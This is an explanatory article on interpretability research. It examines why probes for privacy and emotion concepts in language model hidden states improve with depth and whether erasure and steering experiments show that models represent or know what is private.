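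If later layers do the combining, a non-linear probe should be able to do some of it in early layers. It should therefore beat a linear probe there, with the gap closing with depth. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) show how large such a gap can be in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. They trained a small transformer to do modular division, replacing its usual linear output step with a small neural network. The network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. The linear probe also succeeded in some training runs, where the embeddings happened to form a regular circular pattern.

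Saurez and colleagues use this experiment to explain why linear probes usually work on ordinary transformers. Attention copies content by multiplying hidden states by matrices, and the model scores possible next tokens in the same way. Saurez and colleagues prove that any feature these multiplications can extract must lie in the same subspace in every context. But the proof assumes that the feature is linearly readable, so it doesn't predict which concepts become linear or at which layer. A model could also still use a private fact through its non-linear feed-forward parts.

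In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, the linear and non-linear probes have nearly identical curves for truthfulness, which suggests that the early layers weren't holding a strong truth signal in a non-linear form. The test isn't very sensitive, though, because each probe had about 280 training examples, which is few for finding a complicated pattern among roughly 4,000 coordinates.

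### The concept stands out more from other variation

Separation can also grow because topic, length and wording vary less relative to the concept. A principal component can then switch to the concept, as in the earlier example with two axes, even if a trained probe would have found the concept in earlier layers too. A trained probe also improves if there is less unrelated variation along its own direction.

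*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* measured separation without training a classifier, by comparing the distance between the average true and average false answer at each layer with the spread of answers within each class. Both increased with depth, but the distance increased faster. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the ratio of distance to spread rose through the early layers and levelled off at about the depth where the probes did best. Unrelated variation therefore shrank relative to the gap between the classes, though not in absolute terms.

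This ratio can be very small even when a probe works well, because it includes the spread in every direction. Suppose the hidden states of each class vary independently along 4,096 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1. A typical text is then about 64 units from its class average. If the two averages are 4 units apart, the ratio is only 0.06, yet a probe along the line between them has an AUROC of 0.998.

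Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, found a related pattern using Zou and colleagues' reading vectors. For each of six emotions, they computed a separate vector from each of several datasets, including tweets, dialogues and texts written by a language model. In the early layers of Gemma-2-9B, vectors for the same emotion had little in common, and some pointed in opposite directions. From the middle layers on, they were similar. The early vectors may have captured features of each dataset that varied more than the emotion did, as one would expect from a method based on principal components.

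### Longer vectors and wider histograms

Each layer adds to the running sum, so hidden states also tend to get longer with depth. This stretches the histograms of projections and can make two groups look further apart.

Suppose that at layer 5, private texts have an average projection of 1.0 and harmless texts an average of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. If the hidden states at layer 25 are the same vectors made ten times as long, the averages become 10 and 8 and the standard deviation becomes 5. The gap grows from 0.2 to 2, but the texts rank in the same order. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is about 0.61 at both layers. Dividing the projections at each layer by their standard deviation makes the histograms comparable.

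Scaling all hidden states by the same factor doesn't reduce the overlap between histograms, so it doesn't explain why Zhang and colleagues' two groups overlapped in early layers but differed clearly in later ones. The AUROC can change only if some texts' hidden states grow more than others', or if they change direction.

The same caution applies to the distances Nikolaou and colleagues measured. The closest pair of prompts in Llama-3.1-8B was 620 times as far apart after the last layer as after the first, but some of that increase may only reflect longer vectors. Rounding the weights also increased the smallest distance in all three models they tried, although rounding hardly improves how well a model processes its input. So a larger distance between texts isn't evidence that the model distinguishes private texts from harmless ones.

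### The last token prepares an answer

Many experiments add a question after the text or end the prompt with an unfinished sentence. The last token's final state then has to produce high scores for suitable answers. Since the scoring step is linear, an answer such as "inappropriate" should be easier to read with a linear probe in layers closer to the output.

Maheswaran and Desarkar tested the effect of the prompt directly. They trained a logistic probe at every layer to classify six emotions from the last-token state. They gave the model no question, a question asking it to identify the emotion, or that question with some solved examples. To check whether prompt length mattered, they also wrote a longer question without examples. The table shows test accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B at the first, best and last layers.

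| Prompt | Tweets | Descriptions of events | Texts written to evoke an emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 49%, 57%, 54% | 36%, 73%, 72% | 58%, 97%, 95% |
| Short question | 44%, 81%, 79% | 31%, 81%, 81% | 31%, 97%, 94% |
| Longer question | 48%, 58%, 56% | 36%, 73%, 72% | 46%, 98%, 96% |
| Question with examples | 43%, 78%, 75% | 29%, 82%, 80% | 25%, 98%, 97% |

For tweets, accuracy barely rises with depth when there is no question, but nearly doubles with the short question. For texts written to evoke an emotion, accuracy without a question already reaches 89% at the fourth layer, and adding the question makes almost no difference in later layers. Asking about a concept therefore seems to help more when the text expresses it less clearly.

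Adding a question of any kind either lowered accuracy at the first layer or left it unchanged. This is probably because the last token then belongs to the prompt instead of the text, so information from the text has to move further to reach it. A question can therefore make the accuracy curve steeper at both ends.

The longer question asks for the same thing as the short one, but for tweets and descriptions of events it gives almost the same results as no question. Maheswaran and Desarkar use the longer question to show that length alone doesn't explain the benefit of the examples. The results also show that adding a question isn't enough to produce the late rise. The exact wording may determine whether the model is about to name an emotion at the last token, but this comparison can't confirm that.

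Wang and colleagues' template puts the model in that position, so at least part of the rise in their curves could come from the model preparing its next word. But this effect can be small. Chen and colleagues' probes for user attributes were almost as accurate without the added sentence.

Adding an instruction can also create separation between otherwise identical texts. Saglam and colleagues gave chat models the same questions with and without one sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning. The two versions became perfectly separable as depth increased, more sharply than the scientific fields had. Zhang and colleagues' introductions could produce a rising curve in the same way, even if the model processed the identifiers no differently from other words.

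### Curves that level off or fall

Few of these curves rise all the way to the last layer. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, the AUROC for truthfulness rose through the early layers, stayed high for much of the network and fell slightly near the output. On the three natural-language benchmarks, linear probes did best at layers 13 to 18 of 32 in Llama and Mistral, and at layers 19 to 20 of 28 in Qwen.

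The exact layer at which separation peaks means little. On one benchmark, Llama's AUROC stayed at about 0.998 from layer 12 to layer 24, so tiny differences decided which layer was best. On an easy synthetic benchmark, several late layers reached almost 1.000, so the best layer was essentially arbitrary. A privacy probe that does best at layer 20 may do nearly as well at layer 14.

Maheswaran and Desarkar suggest that separation sometimes falls in the last layers because, if the prompt doesn't ask about the emotion, those layers may replace information about it with whatever helps to predict the next word. The slight fall for truthfulness is consistent with this, because the prompts supplied an answer and didn't ask whether it was true. Syntax would likely show the same pattern, since a model needs it to interpret a sentence but rarely has to output it.

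Saglam and colleagues found that the separation between scientific fields increases towards the output. They also found that larger models separated the fields better, and suggest that wider hidden states capture more complex meanings. By Cover's result, wider hidden states also make any two groups of texts easier to separate, so comparisons between models of different widths are hard to interpret. Width can't explain the rise with depth, because it is the same at every layer of a given model.

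They also estimated how many dimensions the hidden states effectively occupy at each layer. The pattern depended on the architecture and didn't consistently follow the U shape that earlier researchers, including Skean and colleagues in 2025, had reported. A result from one family of models may therefore not hold for another, even for a property as general as this one.

### Telling the explanations apart

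Each explanation predicts a different result when researchers change one part of the measurement and repeat it at every layer.

| Possible cause of the rise | Comparison | Expected result if this is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Attention brings evidence to the last token | Averaged states and last-token states | Averaged states separate the texts from the start, and the last token catches up |
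| Layers combine words into meanings | Linear and non-linear probes | Non-linear probes do better in early layers, and the gap closes with depth |
| Unrelated variation hides the concept from the principal component | First principal component and a trained probe | The probe does well from the start, and the component catches up |
| The last token prepares an answer | Prompts with and without the question | The late rise mostly disappears without the question |
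| Hidden states get longer | Histograms and AUROC | The histograms spread out, but the AUROC stays the same |

Several causes can operate at once, so researchers may need to combine the comparisons. For example, a non-linear probe on last-token states could fail in early layers because attention has moved too little evidence to the last token, even if later layers also combine words into meanings. Training the same probe on averaged states would help separate the two causes, although averaging can make it harder to tell which words belong together.

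Comparing separation with and without a question can take almost no extra compute. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so a question placed after the text doesn't affect the hidden states at the text's own tokens. Researchers can run the full prompt once and read two states at every layer, one at the end of the text and one at the end of the question. If private and harmless texts separate only at the end of the question, the rise in separation with depth depends on the question. If they separate equally well at the end of the text, the model has encoded the difference before it processes the question.

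## From a readable signal to what the model knows

Wang and colleagues attribute privacy leaks to a mismatch between what models represent and what they do, and not to "missing awareness". Getting from a probe score to a claim about awareness takes an argument with four steps:

1. A direction separates new private texts from new harmless ones.
2. The model's hidden states therefore carry the distinction between private and harmless.
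3. The model therefore uses that distinction to produce its output.
4. The model therefore knows what is private.

Each "therefore" needs its own evidence. For the first, suppose good controls have ruled out surface cues such as digits and formality, so the hidden states do contain usable information about privacy. It would still be an open question whether the model uses that information.

### Three conditions for representation

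Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science for saying that part of a model represents a property:

- Information: the hidden states carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the hidden states can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

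Harding proposes a test for each condition. A successful probe shows that the hidden state carries information about the property. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers reduce it without changing anything else in the hidden state. If the model then does worse at its task, it was using the information. To test for misrepresentation, they take an input that the model gets wrong, change the hidden state to indicate the correct value, and check whether the output improves. In Harding's invented example, a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the hidden state to indicate a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

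She treats the conditions as building blocks for a theory, not a strict definition, and expects models to meet them to varying degrees. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts similar versions of the information and use conditions but drops the misrepresentation condition, on the grounds that calling something a representation or a misrepresentation doesn't by itself explain anything.

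The concept of misrepresentation seems worth keeping for privacy because it directs attention to the model's errors. Suppose a model refuses to give out a company's helpline number. If the number's projection onto the privacy direction is as high as a private number's, and lowering that projection makes the model answer, the direction helps to explain the mistake. If lowering the projection changes nothing, the mistake has another cause. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a simpler case, in which a faulty network gives the wrong answer because it treats two different inputs as the same.

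These conditions expose a tension in the "privacy awareness gap". If models encode the right norm even when they leak, the leak doesn't result from misrepresenting the norm. The correct information failed to affect the output, which is evidence that the model didn't use it in those cases. A model might still use the norm at other times, just as a person may occasionally blurt out something they know is a secret, but the evidence for use has to come from those other times.

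The role-plays provide a little of this evidence. If Llama-3.1-8B gave away 85 of the 100 secrets, the 57.5% of its answers that GPT-4o-mini judged appropriate must include all 100 cases where sharing was proper. So it shared more often when sharing was proper, but only by 15 percentage points. A model that always shared or never shared would have been right half the time.

### Information that a model doesn't need

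A probe can detect information that is useless for a model's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with small networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only training sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help with the judgement. Then they probed the networks for tense, using new sentences in both tenses. The probes were right 78% to 83% of the time, compared with 80% to 83% for networks trained on the same amount of unfiltered data and 50% for guessing.

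Much of this information probably came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on general text. In a separate comparison, probes for tense were 75% to 84% accurate in networks that started with those vectors, compared with 60% to 63% in networks that started with random ones.

Large language models have a much broader task than these networks. The next word of an email or a novel can depend on whether somebody is keeping a secret, so a language model is more likely to use information about privacy than these networks were to use tense. But it could use that information to predict the tone of a conversation, for example, without using it to decide what to disclose. A test of use therefore has to measure what the model discloses.

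### Removing the information

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property to predict words by removing that property from the model's final hidden states. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until none beat always choosing the most common label by more than one percentage point. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered states. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy, because those words were visible in the input.

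| Property | Probe accuracy | Always choosing the most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities (people, places and so on) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
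| Beginnings of phrases | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Ends of phrases | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find the beginnings and ends of phrases fairly well, but BERT predicted words slightly better without this information. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction, though six properties are too few to show much. The result for grammatical relations is also weaker than it looks, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states at random harmed word prediction nearly as much as removing the information about these relations.

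The phrase boundaries may still matter elsewhere in BERT, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier layer had already processed them. When they masked the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing the boundary information lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, compared with less than half a point for removing random directions. So whether a model "uses" a property can depend on the layer and the task.

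Removing hundreds of directions is a crude way to delete one concept. *LEACE* (2023) derives the smallest change that leaves the hidden states uncorrelated with the concept. If X is a hidden state and Z its label, the version for labelled texts is

X′ = X − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (Z − E[Z])

where Σ_XZ is the covariance between hidden states and labels, and Σ_ZZ⁺ is the (pseudo)inverse of the labels' variance. Suppose half of the texts are private, with Z = 1, and the rest are harmless, with Z = 0. Then Σ_XZ is δ/4 and Σ_ZZ is 1/4, where δ is again the gap between the class means, so the formula becomes X′ = X − δ(Z − ½). It moves every private text by half the gap towards the harmless ones and every harmless text by half the gap the other way. The two means then coincide, and a linear probe trained in the usual way can't beat one that ignores the hidden state.

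A more common ablation method subtracts each hidden state's projection onto a concept vector. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this is a special case of *LEACE* erasure when the hidden states have mean zero and equal variance in every direction.

If the concept vector isn't parallel to δ, ablating it leaves part of the gap. With a cosine similarity of 0.5, the remaining gap is √(1 − 0.5²), or about 87%, of its original length. This may be why removing the logistic regression direction made no noticeable difference in the earlier experiment on pleasant and unpleasant events. If a model's behavior doesn't change after an ablation, the information may still be there.

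Even a perfect linear erasure can leave the concept in place. In the example with doctors and accountants, both classes have the same mean from the start, so the formula changes nothing, although the hidden states fully determine whether sharing is appropriate. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that non-linear predictors may recover an erased concept, and that equal means don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5, the chance level. For example, if every harmless text scores 0, while 90% of private texts score 1 and 10% score −9, both means are 0 but the AUROC is 0.9.

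An intervention can also remove more than the property it targets. Harding requires it to leave probes for other properties roughly unchanged and points out that the repeated projections in amnesic probing don't ensure this. Elazar and colleagues checked whether other information was lost by giving BERT the correct labels of the removed property and retraining the prediction step. Accuracy recovered fully for most properties but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing those relations had probably destroyed other information too.

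The equivalent test for privacy would erase a model's representation of the difference between appropriate and inappropriate sharing while it answers the role-plays. If the model uses the distinction, its sharing rates in the two kinds of role-play should converge, closing Llama-3.1-8B's 15-point gap. If both rates fall together, the erasure has more likely made the model cautious or damaged it. The "ablation" that Wang and colleagues report leaves out some of their steering directions and doesn't erase anything from the model.

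### What a successful push shows

Steering along a privacy direction can stop a model from disclosing something without making the model treat the information as private. It can also trigger a refusal directly, or disrupt the model so badly that it can't produce a usable answer.

Selective refusals don't show whether the added vector represents privacy or just refusal. Adding the same vector to every hidden state moves harmless texts as far towards "private" as sensitive ones. At the right strength, only the sensitive texts pass the point at which the model refuses, which would explain the narrow useful range in Mistral-7B. But a vector that pushed the model directly towards refusal should produce the same pattern, because a request for somebody's home address probably starts closer to refusal than a question about a landscape.

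A more informative test would be to steer the model and ask it whether a bakery's advertised phone number is private. If steering changes how the model classifies information, the model should start to call such numbers private. If steering only triggers refusals, the model should either decline to answer or still answer correctly.

Researchers can also confuse harmfulness with refusal when they compute a direction by contrasting harmful requests that a model refused with harmless requests that it answered. The two coincide in every example, so the direction may track either one. To separate them, researchers need harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. For privacy, the corresponding examples are secrets the model revealed and harmless details it withheld.

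Random directions of the same length are a good control for disruption, and Harding recommends a similar baseline for interventions in general, but they control poorly for refusal because they hardly move the hidden state towards it. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. If a privacy direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a refusal direction, it moves the hidden state about 19 times as far towards refusal. To test whether refusal explains the effect, a researcher can subtract the refusal component from the privacy direction, restore its length and steer again. If the model no longer withholds secrets, most of the original effect came from the refusal component.

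Steering experiments also need a check on answer quality, because leakage can fall while the answers get worse. In one comparison, Wang and colleagues trained the probe's direction permanently into Llama-3.1-8B. Leakage in the role-plays fell from 42.5% to 37.0%, but appropriate answers also fell, from 57.5% to 36.0%. At least 27% of the answers were therefore neither leaks nor appropriate.

Finally, researchers can both add and subtract a vector. If adding it makes a model withhold more, subtracting it should make the model disclose more, whereas steering that simply damages the model should reduce disclosure in both cases. Chen and colleagues' location study comes closest to this test, since they steered replies towards both less and more detail.

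The effect should also grow steadily with the strength of the push, at least until the model breaks down. Wang and colleagues' single direction, which was meant to protect privacy, did not show this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. At half strength, it roughly doubled leakage on ConfAIde, and it reduced leakage only at full strength, where the model could no longer follow instructions.

### Recognising private text and producing it

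The sign of the direction may be part of the problem. Wang and colleagues' probe direction points towards appropriate sharing. For steering with a single direction, they reverse it to push the model towards "inappropriate", expecting it to withhold more. One could equally argue for the opposite sign, because pushing towards "appropriate" might make the model's own reply follow the norm, though it might also make the model treat a betrayal as acceptable. The direction comes from prompting the model to judge other people's disclosures, which doesn't determine how it affects a model that is composing a disclosure itself.

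A model can recognise private text without being about to produce any. Consider two prompts:

- "My number is 555 0142. What is the capital of France?"
- "You can reach Dana on"

After the question about France, the model has read a private number but is about to write "Paris", whereas after the words about Dana it may be about to write a private number without having read one. A direction that tracks personal details in the input should therefore score the question about France higher, and a direction that tracks what the model is about to write should score the words about Dana higher. The training examples suggest that Zhang and colleagues' direction tracks the input and that Batra and colleagues' direction tracks the coming output.

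Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, report that directions computed from contrasting examples did not reliably change the likelihood of personal data in a model's output. This is consistent with recognising personal data and producing it being at least partly separate processes, although a poor choice of examples could also explain it. A developer's monitor that detects phone numbers in a document may therefore give no warning before the model outputs one memorised in training.

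### When a representation counts as a belief

A representation that a model uses may still not amount to knowledge. Philosophers usually take knowledge to require belief, and a belief is about a whole claim, such as "telling Bob would betray Steve's confidence", not just a topic such as health or money. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for internal representations of truth. A representation can meet each standard to some degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief. The table adapts the standards to privacy.

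| Standard | Requirement | Possible test for privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where the model should know the answer | Disclosures that nearly everyone would judge the same way |
| Coherence | It respects logic and doesn't change with the wording | Negated and paraphrased disclosures |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way across subjects | One direction for medicine, work and friendship |
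| Use | The model relies on it as it would on a belief | Consistent changes across many tasks after an intervention |

Researchers can measure a probe's accuracy only on cases with a settled answer. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many other properties coincide with truth in such cases, such as being both true and easy to verify online. In a privacy dataset, "inappropriate" may similarly coincide with "most people would be embarrassed". Contested cases, such as a journalist revealing a politician's illness, could separate the two properties, but they have no agreed label to test against.

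Coherence is a demanding standard for probes. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested published truth probes trained on sentences without negations. On a dataset of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when negated sentences were added, even after some training on other negations. This test is easy to adapt to privacy. "Nancy told Bob Steve's secret" describes a privacy violation and "Nancy did not tell Bob Steve's secret" doesn't, but both would score highly on a direction that tracks talk of secrets. Researchers don't appear to have published this test for a privacy direction.

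The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Wang and colleagues' probe transferred from their templates to ConfAIde, while Das and Fioretto found that the relevant direction depends on the context. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical requirement, because a model without it could still have beliefs in some sense. It could track the truth piecemeal, with no single representation of its beliefs, which would make them hard for anyone to read.

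Whether a model uses a representation is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, because a belief's effect depends on context. Someone who believes that a fact is secret may guard it, sell it or joke about it. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine altering a model's representation of the sentence "umbrellas help keep people dry" and checking whether the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain. For privacy, a researcher could alter the representation of the fact that Alex told Cameron about the eating disorder in confidence. This should change Cameron's reply to Kendall, the model's prediction of how Alex would react to a leak, and its account of why Cameron hesitated. An intervention that changes only how often the model refuses would be weak evidence of a belief.

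### How far the knowledge claim holds up

The best argument that models know what is private combines several kinds of evidence. Matched pairs rule out names and topics as explanations for a probe's success, and the probe trained on them still ranked ConfAIde's independently written texts fairly well. Models also withhold private information most of the time in some tests. For example, Llama-3.1-8B refused to share in 70.4% of cases on ConfAIde's longer scenarios. Occasional leaks don't refute the claim, because people who sometimes gossip still know what a secret is.

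A language model trained only to predict words could still track what is private. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a system's goal doesn't dictate how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helps. Stories, emails and advice columns often involve people keeping or breaking confidences, so a model that tracks who may know what should predict these texts better.

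The failure of one direction is also weak evidence against the claim that a model represents privacy-sensitive content. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists assumptions behind methods of this kind, including that a concept is a linear direction, that it stays the same across contexts and that it sits in a single layer. If any of these is wrong, researchers can fail to find a concept that the model has.

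The main argument against the claim is that a model might have learned a collection of associations, such as that health, journalists, employers and parties are a bad combination, which could explain the same evidence much more simply. These associations would carry over to any dataset that shares them, including ConfAIde. The high refusal rate on ConfAIde is also ambiguous, because its longer scenarios are about keeping confidences, and a model that is cautious about all personal topics would do well on them. The balanced role-plays also include cases that call for sharing, and the model's behaviour in the role-plays depended only weakly on whether sharing was appropriate.

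At present, the associations seem to explain the results about as well as knowledge does. The difference between the two is smaller than it appears, since much of what people know about discretion may also consist of rules of thumb. But people can apply the idea of privacy to unfamiliar norms. A text might describe a community where everyone announces their salary and nobody may reveal a birthday. A model that relies on familiar associations should still protect salaries, while one that understands privacy as a matter of local norms should protect birthdays. If a privacy direction is part of how the second model does this, revealed birthdays should score as violations and announced salaries should not.
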